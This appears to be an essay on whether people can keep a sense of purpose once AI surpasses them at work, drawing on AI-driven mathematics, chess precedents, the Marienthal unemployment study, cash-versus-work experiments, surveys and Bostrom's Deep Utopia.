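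The limited evidence gives some support to each. In August, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University, who helped write a human version of the unit distance proof, told The Washington Post that the best models explained the easy steps at length and rushed the hard ones. But after an OpenAI model connected earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom and constructed an infinite structure called a non-sofic group, the two mathematicians quickly published a simpler version and built on it. A superintelligence would presumably be an excellent teacher. But human mathematicians had to simplify their ideas to make progress themselves, whereas a machine might do so only if someone asked.

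Tao has a different worry about understanding. In a passage that Baker quotes, he writes that mathematicians usually pose problems because trying to solve them develops the field, and seldom because they desperately want the answers. If AI solves a problem too early and reveals little about how it was solved, mathematics as a whole could end up worse off.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that people will always decide what is interesting. Most true theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value people give them, and a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*". He thinks mathematicians may stop prizing proofs once they are easy to produce. He compares this to appraisers lowering the price of gold after someone discovers how to make it cheaply, which nobody would call cheating.

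Braverman is right that no machine, even a superintelligence, can make this decision for people. But it could predict what they would find interesting, perhaps better than they could themselves, which would leave them little work in deciding. His argument also doesn't explain why anyone else should pay for what mathematicians value. For that he relies on safety, writing that even if AI is the last invention people need, a society that wants to stay in charge of it needs many people who can think mathematically and don't simply defer to its output. Good left this problem open when he expected people to learn from the machine how to control it.

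Other mathematicians want as little to do with AI as possible. According to Barak, a mathematician named Weinreich has called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Departments would reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and give more credit for papers written without it. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson compares this to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities.

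The comparison is funny but misses part of what upsets people. When Hardy received Ramanujan's identities, he also gained someone to talk to. Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who marvels at the human brains behind a paper when she reads it and feels in conversation with mathematicians from centuries ago. She compares AI-generated mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band, which she would not buy.

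More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration since June. According to The Washington Post, it urges researchers to use AI responsibly, which includes verifying their results and citing earlier work properly. Etingof and Gerovitch note that the declaration also sets out five values typical of mathematical research and warns that AI endangers all five.

### How far chess is a guide to mathematics

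Baker expects people to go on doing mathematics for the same reason they still play chess. *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* calls this the only interesting consolation, but rejects it because chess is self-contained. Hardly anyone benefits when two superhuman programs play each other, so human players don't lose customers to them. But a superhuman mathematician could help design drugs or engines, and companies that waited for a person to understand each result would lose out to companies that didn't.

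This is a good argument that machines will supply the theorems that other people use. It doesn't show that people will stop doing mathematics for themselves, but the essay also argues that few people can keep up an activity for long when nobody else cares about it. Its author still writes code for pleasure, now that AI does much of the programming, but finds that the community has changed. People who used to discuss programming languages now discuss how to manage AI agents, and someone who designs an elegant new language may wonder whether anyone will use it.

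Chess has avoided this because tournaments forbid help from computers, so a victory still reflects the winner's own skill. The board is also reset after every game. In mathematics, Binder points out, a theorem stays proved, and some branches have died out once their interesting problems were gone. His example is invariant theory after David Hilbert's work. A student may enjoy rediscovering a known proof, but that doesn't reopen the problem.

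Weinreich's proposals would create something like a human league for mathematics. Barak wonders whether its papers could cite results that used AI. Banning such citations would force members to ignore a growing part of what people know, while allowing them would make much of the members' work depend on machines' results. The league would also need money. Chess players can live on prizes and sponsorship because millions of people enjoy watching them, but few people would watch mathematicians work. Teaching is a likelier source of money, for as long as students want human teachers.

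The usefulness of mathematics might also help human mathematicians for a while. People have more reason to want someone who understands the mathematics behind a new aircraft or a new code for protecting bank accounts than to want someone to check a chess program's moves, where a mistake only loses a game. Lean can already check a proof without a human reader, so humans are left mostly with checking that the theorem is the one people wanted. They would be needed for this only until people had good reason to trust a machine with it as well.

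### What was still human around these fields

Machines surpassed chess players, Go players and mathematicians while people still ran everything else. A chess program can beat Gukesh, but people organize his matches, sponsor them and take an evening off work to watch. Most of these people earn their living doing work that machines can't yet do as well. If machines could do everything, the audience might have more free time for chess or less money to spend on it, and we can't infer which from the history of chess.

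Individuals could also move to other fields. Lee could retire from Go and still find work that people did better than machines. Jacob Tsimerman, who received one of the highest honours in mathematics in July, announced at the ceremony that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that people with doctorates in mathematics have always done well outside universities because they can think analytically. A superintelligence would also be better at analytical thinking, so a displaced mathematician would have no other field in which people still outperformed machines.

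Chess and Go may also be unusually favourable examples, remembered because the players carried on. Binder mentions a less favourable precedent, the human "computers" who did calculations for a living. Their customers only wanted the answer, and the work disappeared when electronic machines took it over. The champions of 2026 are a similarly selective sample, since they don't include the children whom machines discouraged from taking up chess.

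In mathematics, the most telling evidence will come from people who have not yet entered the field. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. They responded with anger and frustration. They had chosen mathematics when people were still the best at it. Someone who begins a doctorate next autumn will choose it after machines have surpassed people, roughly as Gukesh did with chess, but mathematics has no separate competition for humans.

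## Studies of people who live without needed work

Since the 1930s, psychologists and economists have studied people whose labour nobody nearby wanted. These people had no alternative work, whereas a mathematician whom machines have surpassed can still teach or join an AI company. Researchers in both fields have also studied people who received enough money to work less.

### Marienthal

Marienthal was an Austrian mill village about twenty miles from Vienna. *The Marienthal investigation* (Oeser, 1939) gives its population as 1,486. The mill closed in 1929, and more than two years later only one family in five had a member with regular work. The village became famous through Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal*, which first appeared in German in 1933.

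Ten psychologists spent about 120 working days there. They gave out clothes, held medical consultations and ran a course in pattern drawing, taking notes on the people who came. They also collected library records, asked villagers to write down what they did each hour and, from a concealed window, timed people walking down the main street.

They found that people who suddenly had unlimited free time did less with it. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The main socialist newspaper lost 60% of its subscribers despite a special rate for the unemployed, while a lighter paper that cost more than twice as much lost only 27%. The village park, once a source of pride, became overgrown. A 33-year-old man described his late morning with the words "in the meantime midday comes around".

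The decline was uneven. The theatre club put on four productions in the year the mill closed and ten the year after, once the initial panic had passed, though its manager had to push people to act. Jahoda and colleagues estimated that 23% of families were unbroken, 70% resigned and 7% broken. Resigned families were fairly calm and looked after their homes and children, but they had no plans or hopes. These percentages are rough because the researchers had detailed records on only a hundred families, whom others had identified as the neediest, and because the team developed its categories intuitively, as Lazarsfeld later admitted. Clavey (2019) links the study to the Marxist politics of interwar Austria, but political bias probably doesn't explain the result, since many Marxists expected mass unemployment to cause revolt rather than apathy.

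Women fared differently. The researchers watched 68 men and 32 women on the main street, and 39 of the men stopped at least three times on their way, compared with 3 of the women. The women had lost their wages from the mill, but they still had to feed their children and mend clothes that nobody could afford to replace. Jahoda and colleagues called them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed", and found no sign that they had lost their sense of time as the men had. Being needed seems to have kept their days in order. Still, many wanted to return to the mill, and not only for the money, even though working there had meant doing the housework late at night after an eight-hour shift.

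Marienthal cannot show whether people suffered from having no work or from having no money. Many families had lost about three-quarters of their income, and the poorest were generally in the worst state. People caught doing casual work could also lose their unemployment relief for a long time, so some of the idleness was compulsory.

### What a job supplies besides pay

Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory of what people lose along with a job. Pay is the obvious benefit. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* lists five others that she identified:

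- a time structure for the day, week and year
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a share in a purpose larger than one's own
- status and identity
- activity that somebody requires

Her theory explains why the men of Marienthal did not enjoy their leisure. According to *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, people live by timetables that institutions set for them from kindergarten onwards, so they cannot easily organize their own time when they lose a job. If so, the problem is partly habit, and people who grew up without such timetables might manage better.

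Most of the items on Jahoda's list don't require the work to be useful. A pointless job can still get someone out of bed and among colleagues. The main exception is contributing to a larger purpose, and even then believing that one contributes may be enough.

### Pay with work and pay without it

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tested whether work matters apart from income by paying some people to work and giving others the same money without work. The sample was 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where refugees cannot legally work. Only 11% of them had worked in the previous month.

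The researchers randomly assigned blocks of the camps to one of three conditions for eight weeks. In the work group, people earned an average of 450 taka a week, about $5.30, for recording four times a day what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. People in the cash group received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute weekly survey. The control group answered the same survey for 50 taka.

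Work improved well-being by 0.21 units on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures. Cash alone improved it by 0.06, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations in the work group. For comparison, a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers had reduced depression by 0.15 standard deviations.

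The experiment only partly supports Jahoda's list. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference to their well-being. Workers spent the rest of their time much as the cash group did, and had only slightly more conversations. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men rated themselves higher when they worked and lower when they received only cash, while women rated themselves higher in both cases. Hussam and colleagues suggest that men, as the traditional breadwinners, may experience the cash as a handout. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because, apart from the calendar, the researchers did not vary each feature of the job separately.

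The experiment also bears on a joke by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge. In a three-sentence note on automation, printed directly after Good's 1962 chapter on intelligent machines, he suggested that being unemployed was "a harder job than most" and that society should pay for it accordingly. If the pay were high enough, he wrote, people would willingly give up half of it to have a job.

After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week of work. Those willing to work for nothing could instead take 200 taka, 44% of their old weekly pay, for a short survey. Most still chose to work. The share is 66% in the published abstract, but the detailed results in the working paper imply about 55%. Selfridge's guess was therefore close, at least for an easy part-time job in a place with little else to do.

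In October 2020, a programme in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, began offering a voluntary job to every long-term unemployed resident. For *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) randomly assigned people to start earlier or later and compared the two groups. The jobs improved economic and other kinds of well-being, but not physical health. The effects seem to have begun before the work did, since people still waiting for their jobs already reported greater well-being, status and social inclusion than similar people in other towns. Their days were presumably as empty as before, so the routine of a job can't explain the difference. They may have felt better because they expected to have more money, or because they felt wanted.

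### Money for people who can keep working

Lottery winners have less need to work, but their work remains as useful to others as before. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. They compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gain did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and not statistically significant.

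However, the winners worked only modestly less. Few could have afforded to stop for good, since even a prize of $200,000 was worth less than six years of their average earnings. The study is good evidence that a windfall does no lasting harm, but it provides little evidence about a life without work.

The largest American trial of a guaranteed income has the same limitation. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payments raised household income by about 40%. They reduced the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They were more satisfied with their lives in the first year,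 but this difference disappeared by the second. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the relief from stress was large but also brief.

Smaller trials have had more encouraging results. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* reports lower mental distress among 131 people in Stockton, California, who received $500 a month for two years. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) reports that recipients in a trial among Black women in Georgia were still sleeping better and feeling less distressed after two years. The larger trial deserves more weight because it had more participants and 96% of them answered its final survey, but it is still unclear whether the benefits last.

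None of these programmes produced a community of people who had stopped working. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) reviews 122 American pilots. In the four largest randomized trials with employment results, the payments reduced employment by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The review also warns against generalizing from temporary payments to a permanent income for everyone. Someone who expects the money to stop in three years has a good reason to keep a job. *New Research*, a web page that lists papers from the $1,000-a-month trial, mentions some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

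### Retiring from unemployment

Many retired people are content without work. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used annual interviews with the same people in Germany from 1984 to 2009 and found that employed people were, on average, as satisfied with their lives after retiring as before. Long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied when they retired.

Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), quoting a summary by the journalist Catherine Rampell, reports that unemployed people gained about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when they retired, about twice the gain from getting married. By the Swedish estimate, a lottery prize of about $420,000 would produce the same improvement, though such a comparison between countries is very rough.

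This gain is surprising because retirement hardly changes an unemployed person's day: it brings no new colleagues, appointments or duties. Hetschko and colleagues argue that unemployed people feel better once they retire because society expects healthy people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. They can therefore stop thinking of themselves as failures. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers add that retirement returns people to the level of satisfaction they had before they last became unemployed. They conclude that the loss of identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment.

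That may be too strong, because a pension can feel more secure than unemployment benefit, and a pensioner no longer has to send out applications and read rejections. In Rampell's summary, hope keeps the unemployed unhappy. Marienthal provides a little support for this. One man there wrote 130 applications in his first year without a job and received no replies. He ended up in despair, while many of his neighbours had stopped expecting anything and were fairly calm. Hetschko and colleagues did account for other changes in people's lives, and their poster reports a larger gain for men than for women, which fits their explanation if the expectation to have a job weighs more heavily on men.

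### Why unemployment hurts more than retirement

People without jobs differ in several ways at once, so it helps to compare the groups directly.

| Group | Money | Did others expect them to work? | Did most people around them work? | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal's unemployed | Very little | Yes | No | Most families resigned |
| Refugees with cash only | More than before, but still poor | The men, at least | No | Little change |
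| Refugees with paid work | Same as the cash group | The men, at least | No | Clear improvement |
| Unemployed Germans | Benefits or savings | Yes | Yes | Lower than among the employed |
| Unemployed Germans who retired | Usually a pension | No | Yes | Clear improvement |
| Employed Germans who retired | Usually a pension | No | Yes | No change on average |
| Swedish lottery winners | Much more than before | Yes, and most still did | Yes | Small, lasting gain in life satisfaction |

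Income explains part of the pattern. Poverty clearly made things worse in Marienthal, and lottery winners were more satisfied mainly because they were happier with their finances. But the two groups of refugees received the same amount of money, and only those who worked for it felt much better. The refugees were still poor even with the money, so the experiment can't show how they would have felt if they had plenty of money and no work.

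Another possible explanation is that people usually choose to retire or to cut their hours after a windfall, whereas few choose unemployment. The poster by Hetschko and colleagues weakens this explanation, because it reports that unemployed people gained even more when retirement was outside their control. They seem to have been better off unable to look for work than having to look for it. Someone whose employer forces her out of a job she loves may well feel differently, and an average of no change among employed people who retire could include many such cases.

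Stigma fits the evidence best. It explains why retirement helps people whose days stay the same, and why refugee men felt less valuable to their families when they received money without earning it. It would also explain why the residents of Gramatneusiedl felt better once they knew they would get a job.

**Unemployment was still hard when nearly everyone was unemployed**, though in Marienthal this made it somewhat easier. Political hostility declined, and neighbours brought soup to each other's children. One woman at first thought her husband was the only man who couldn't find work and kept sending him out to look for it. She presumably stopped blaming him when she learned that the whole village was in the same position. Yet most families still became resigned. In the refugee camps, a job made people feel better about themselves even though hardly anybody there worked.

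It seems that the expectation to work can survive after the work has gone. Both communities had lost their work only two or three years earlier, and people outside still had jobs. Marienthal's authorities withdrew one woman's relief because they thought her husband should be able to find work on the land. The expectation might have faded after a generation, but neither study lasted long enough to test this.

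### If nobody were needed

No group in the table lived under the combination of conditions that would exist if machines did all useful work. If people received a share of the proceeds, they would have plenty of money, and nobody would have a reason to blame them for not working. That would remove poverty and, in time, perhaps the stigma, which were probably two of the main causes of misery among the people in these studies. This gives us some reason to doubt that mass unemployment after superintelligence would feel like mass unemployment in 1931.

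The experience of pensioners is much weaker evidence that people would be content without being needed. Pensioners can tell themselves that they have done their share, but a twenty-year-old who has never had a job would have to get her sense of worth from something else. Pensioners also live among people who still need them, for instance to look after a grandchild while the parents are at work. If the parents didn't work and a machine could look after the child just as well, the grandparents might still be welcome, but nobody would depend on them.

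The women of Marienthal coped better than their husbands with the closing of the mill, apparently because their families couldn't do without them. Jahoda's theory would explain this by time structure and required activity, which a club or a strict hobby might also provide. But if the women coped better partly because they knew their children would go hungry without them, a hobby would be a poor substitute. The study can't separate these explanations, because the same housework gave the women both a timetable and a reason to keep to it.

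A government could also create jobs for people who wanted them, as the researchers did in the camps. Whether this would work probably depends on what people believed about the jobs. Hussam and colleagues mention a finding that 94% of workers in jobs sociologists had considered useless or alienating still found their work meaningful, so people are evidently good at seeing a point in what they do. The refugees had heard that aid organizations needed better information about life in the camps, which was plausible because nobody else was collecting it. They would have found this harder to believe if they and their families had known that a machine could count the neighbours more accurately.

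## Experiments and surveys on how people see themselves beside capable machines

Unlike the refugees in Bangladesh, many people now have machines to compare themselves with. Psychologists have begun to test how the comparison affects people's idea of what a human is and how much they enjoy their work. Most of these experiments last minutes or hours, and the machines in them fall far short of superintelligence.

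### What people consider essential to being human

When AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing the news soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. They suspected that people were treating AI as a rival group and changing their idea of humanity to stay distinct from it. They tested this in experiments published as *The AI Effect* (2023).

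*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main study, by Santoro and Monin, who listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as being moral, having a sense of humour and feeling love. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

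People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential but, to the researchers' surprise, did not rate the shared ones as less essential. Simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. With nearly 5,000 participants across four experiments, Santoro and Monin could detect small shifts, so the finding doesn't by itself mean that anyone's view of humanity changed much. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they note that the participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made it familiar, and ask whether people who now use such systems routinely still feel threatened.

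A later set of experiments found almost the reverse. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, studied 920 people in China. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act. Another read that robots were still in their infancy, like the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and a third read nothing. Everyone then rated abilities such as planning, thought and communication from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 for those who read about capable robots, 5.01 for those who read nothing and 5.20 for those who read about primitive robots. The gap between the first two averages is a little under half a standard deviation.

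In a second experiment, people again rated agency lower after reading about capable robots, but their ratings of the capacity to feel stayed between 6.1 and 6.2 whatever they read. Only the rating of agency, the trait humans share with robots, changed. Santoro and Monin had found the opposite, with a change in the ratings of distinctively human traits but not of shared ones.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier research used traits people had long associated with machines, such as doing computations, so there was little left to downgrade. That can't be the whole explanation, because communication was on both lists. The rating scale may matter more. People use it to compare humans with robots, so someone who has just learned that robots can plan might move her answer towards the robots without thinking that planning matters any less to people. Xu and colleagues also propose that people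 downgrade agency because they feel the boundary with machines blurring, but by their own figures that feeling explains only about a fifth of the effect in the second experiment.

People can also stop seeing an ability as uniquely human without thinking less of themselves. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), people rated their own capacities to act and to feel before and after reading a language model's responses. Afterwards they rated their own capacities higher, but considered them less unique to humans. Some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice.

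*AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when a machine shows social and emotional skills, people attribute a humanlike mind to it, and then judge other people, particularly employees, as less human and treat them worse. For example, a customer might be ruder to a receptionist after talking to a charming chatbot. The effect was weaker when the machine had abilities incompatible with being human, because people then contrasted it with humans. A superintelligence could produce either reaction, depending on whether it presented itself as a friend or as something alien.

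### Moving the boundary

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the written version of a 2024 talk, Aaronson considers what people would still be for if AI went well and could do nearly everything. He complains about goalpost-moving. For decades, people regarded chess as the pinnacle of human strategic insight. After Deep Blue won, they said they had always known a computer could play chess, and that Go was the truly deep game. After AlphaGo, the test became a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

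Aaronson predicts from this pattern that, within years, AI built by roughly present methods will match or beat the best human at any contest with objective rules, given enough examples to learn from. He excludes contests designed specifically to tell humans from machines, and he leaves open whether the remaining contests cover everything people care about.

Miah, in *The AI Delusion*, describes the insistence on human uniqueness as an old reflex with religious, philosophical and scientific versions. Monin points out that people stressed language, reason and logic when they compared themselves with animals, but stress feeling when they compare themselves with machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. This makes feeling a convenient way for people to set themselves apart from machines,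 but they presumably share it with other animals, such as dogs.

It can be reasonable to move the boundary. Before 1997, someone might have thought that only a generally intelligent being could play chess at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue played at that level but could do almost nothing else, so the belief was wrong and it made sense to stop treating chess as a mark of general intelligence. It is also reasonable to stop calling an ability uniquely human once a machine has it.

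It is a problem when someone keeps believing that humans have something no machine can match, and finds a new reason each time the old one fails. After machines' successes at chess, Go and the Olympiad, the next reason deserves less confidence than the first did. One way to tell whether people are learning or making excuses is to ask them in advance what a machine would have to do to change their minds, and then see whether they change them once a machine does it.

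Some people do seem to resist the evidence itself. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) summarizes ten studies of people who believe that AI can gain only at humanity's expense. This belief made AI seem a greater threat to human identity, and people responded by denying its competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior. This reaction is worse than the one Santoro and Monin found, because people can value love more highly without being wrong about what machines can do.

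Aaronson thinks human frailty will remain special. He never wanted to frame an AI's poem or picture, however good, because he could get a thousand others like it by refreshing the page. People don't live long enough to produce every possible book, so it means something when they settle on one. In Imas's experiment with art prints, being the only copy added more to the value of a human-made print than to an AI-made one, which gives this view some support. But a machine could produce one poem and then delete itself, and Aaronson admits his distinction is unfair to AI.

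Aaronson had already made fun of this move in a 2022 poem, *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*. The "god of the gaps" is a god whom believers credit with whatever science can't yet explain, so its role shrinks as science advances. Aaronson puts humanity in that position. Machines surpass people at everything anyone can measure, and people are left with the limits of their brains, "which we'll strategically redefine as our last strengths". Even then, he writes, you will always be best at calculating what you in particular would do, because you can register your prediction by doing it, though by that standard a falling leaf is also the best predictor of where it will land.

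When the writer Gwern asked GPT-3 to complete the poem, it produced a more conventional message about machines never duplicating the human spirit. Aaronson replied that this missed the irony. If anyone set up a contest in "wondrous human spirit" with observable criteria, machines would eventually win that too. Only individual quirks would be left, and they don't amount to a talent that only people have. A contest can't settle whether people need such a talent to matter, because that is a moral question.

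### Working with a machine that does most of the work

Experiments on motivation have mostly used ordinary office and writing tasks. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. Some used ChatGPT for one task, such as writing an email or a performance review, and then did another alone, while others did both alone. ChatGPT improved the work people did with it, but not their later work. When they returned to working alone, they felt more in control. However, Fortune (2025) reports that their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

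This is mildly discouraging for people who, like Aaronson, expect to keep working for enjoyment. But the participants hadn't chosen their tasks, and few people write performance reviews for enjoyment. Chess players prepare with programs and then play without them, and they don't seem to find the game dull.

How much people decide when working with AI seems to affect their satisfaction. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone, then wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next day. One randomly chosen group could only approve or reject what the AI produced at every stage. Another came up with the idea and outline before the AI drafted the story, and a third worked with the AI throughout. All three groups took about the same amount of time, but the students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied.

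Readers also found their stories less interesting, rating them 4.72 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for stories the same students had written alone. These students may therefore have been unhappy because the AI wrote dull stories that they weren't allowed to improve. A superintelligence would write better ones, and we can't tell from the experiment whether approving an excellent story is more satisfying than approving a dull one.

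On the first day of the experiment, students who scored higher on a test of verbal creativity wrote better stories, but the relationship disappeared when students used AI. This hints at an effect on identity, because a student who had always been the creative one in her class could no longer see that in her results.

Other research is more encouraging. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites evidence that employees find work more meaningful when they treat AI as a teammate, take part in decisions and remain accountable for the outcome. *Generative AI an academic equalizer* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching raised students' motivation. The result for students seems more likely to hold under superintelligence, because students would still have to do their own learning. An employee's part in a decision would become a formality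 if the machine decided better alone.

*Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, a paper about journalism and communication students, notes that comparing oneself with a better performer doesn't affect everyone the same way psychologically. Lee Sedol responded to AlphaGo first by studying harder and, three years later, by retiring.

A profession may also matter less to most people's identity than it did to Lee's. In American University's *2026 Final topline* (2026), 28% of respondents called their job or career extremely important to their personal identity, compared with 56% for family and friends and 53% for values and beliefs. But people may not notice how much they rely on a job until they lose it, and the German studies of unemployment and retirement suggest that many do rely on it.

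### What people expect

The most direct survey evidence on purpose comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025), a survey of 1,005 American adults from 17 to 20 July 2025. It asked how a "Humanity-Plus-AI future" was likely to affect twelve human capacities by 2035, including "self-identity, meaning, and purpose in life", compared with life before advanced AI tools. The center had put the same items to a non-random sample of 301 experts about six months earlier and reported their answers in *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025).

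| Effect of AI by 2035 on people's... | Public: more negative / more positive | Experts: more negative / more positive |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 42% / 9% | 39% / 18% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% / 9% | 50% / 14% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% / 16% | 30% / 40% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 45% / 17% | 30% / 39% |

The experts were much more hopeful than the public about thinking skills, but only slightly more hopeful about purpose. Evidently, people can expect AI to make them more capable without expecting it to make their lives more meaningful. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) also found more worry among better-educated Americans, who usually welcome new technology more than others. Their identity may depend more on the abilities that AI is acquiring, though the survey didn't test this.

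The same Americans were less pessimistic about the overall effect of language models on "the essence of being human" than about their effects on specific capacities. Only 25% expected the overall effect to be mostly for the worse, and 41% expected good and bad in fairly equal measure. But for each of the twelve capacities, between 38% and 55% expected more harm than good. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) also reports pessimism about creativity, with 53% saying AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively and 16% saying it would improve it.

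A superintelligence might be very good at advising people on what to do with their lives, but they might not feel that the purpose they arrived at was theirs. In March 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether a purpose they had clarified with AI would still feel like their own (*Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI*, 2026). 22% agreed, 45% disagreed and 33% were neutral. The question was hypothetical for anyone who had never used AI this way. People often find a purpose with help from a parent, a teacher or a priest and later regard it as their own, so those who try it with AI may be less troubled than they expect.

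All of these surveys are American, and none of these questions mentions superintelligence. The July 2025 respondents answered before AI had solved any famous mathematical problem.

### What people do

People's behaviour doesn't always match their worries. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), which questioned 1,519 American adults in early September, found that 59% had asked an AI chatbot a question in the past month. Using chatbots is consistent with pessimism about humanity, since a person can find one useful for her own letters and still think everyone's use of them will make people worse at writing.

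Choosing a degree is a more serious commitment than asking a chatbot a question, but enrolment figures don't record students' reasons for their choices. A fall in computing enrolment therefore doesn't by itself show that people avoid fields where machines excel.

Students might have heard that companies were hiring fewer junior programmers, possibly because of AI, a weak market for technology jobs, or both. They might also have moved to new degrees in AI or data science that the figures count separately. A fall in the number of foreign students could also lower enrolment, regardless of what anyone thought about AI.

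Even if AI were the main cause, the students might be worried about money rather than about being second best. Chess kept growing after machines surpassed people, but few chess players ever expected to earn a living from it. Data on hobby programming would help separate the two explanations. If teenagers avoid computing degrees because the jobs are disappearing, many should still write games for fun. If they are discouraged because a machine writes better games, the hobby should decline too.

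## Thought experiments about purpose when human effort is not needed

Even if machines do some things better than people, people today can still expect that others will need them for something. Nobody has lived in a world where that expectation would be false, so philosophers have to imagine one. The most thorough attempt is *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024), which supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and use it well. Bostrom can then set aside the problems of wages and political power and ask what people would have to live for.

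### From a world without jobs to a world without effort

In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", the loss of jobs, from "deep redundancy", where almost any human effort is superfluous. Bostrom considers shallow redundancy relatively superficial. A good leisure culture could teach people to enjoy hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. They would still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn Italian.

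Under deep redundancy, a person wouldn't have to exercise to get fit or study to learn Italian. Nanobots could condition her muscles while she slept, and AI-directed brain editing could give her the ability to speak Italian.

Bostrom's reasoning is much the same for each activity. If a runner runs for a result, such as fitness, a machine can give her that without the running. If she runs because she enjoys it, she can get the enjoyment from a pill, at least in the most extreme version of Bostrom's world, where people can change their emotions that way. The only reason left is that she wants to run for its own sake. This shows that many of our reasons for making an effort are really reasons for wanting something else, though it doesn't prove that running would be pointless.

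Raising children is a harder case, because the result matters more to the child than to the parent making the effort. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, a review by Ginevra Davis, reports Bostrom's conclusion that "D.I.Y. parenting" would always do some harm if an AI nanny never lost patience and always knew what a child needed. By that reasoning, a father who insisted on reading the bedtime story himself would be putting his own pleasure ahead of his daughter's good. This treats the story as a service, like a vaccination, that she should get from whoever provides it best, but the nanny can't provide what she wants if she wants to spend the evening with her father.

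### What Bostrom thinks could remain

According to The Independent, Bostrom sets out "five rings of defence" against futility. They include new kinds of experience that enhanced minds could enjoy; "artificial purpose", or taking on goals that nobody needs to pursue; and "sociocultural entanglement", such as making a gift by hand for someone you love. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander orders Bostrom's suggestions by how much a person demands before her happiness stops feeling like a cheat. The table follows his order.

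| What she insists on | What Bostrom's world could offer |
|---|---|
| Feeling happy, and feeling that life has meaning | Safe, direct control over her own brain |
| Appreciating something worthwhile | Art and scientific truths, with a mind improved enough to appreciate them |
| Difficulty and the possibility of failure | Sport and games, including climbing mountains |
| Making a difference to someone | A friend who has pledged to be sad unless she succeeds |
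| A difference that nobody arranged for her benefit | Religious observance, or a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her |
| A unique contribution to the lives of many living people | Perhaps nothing |

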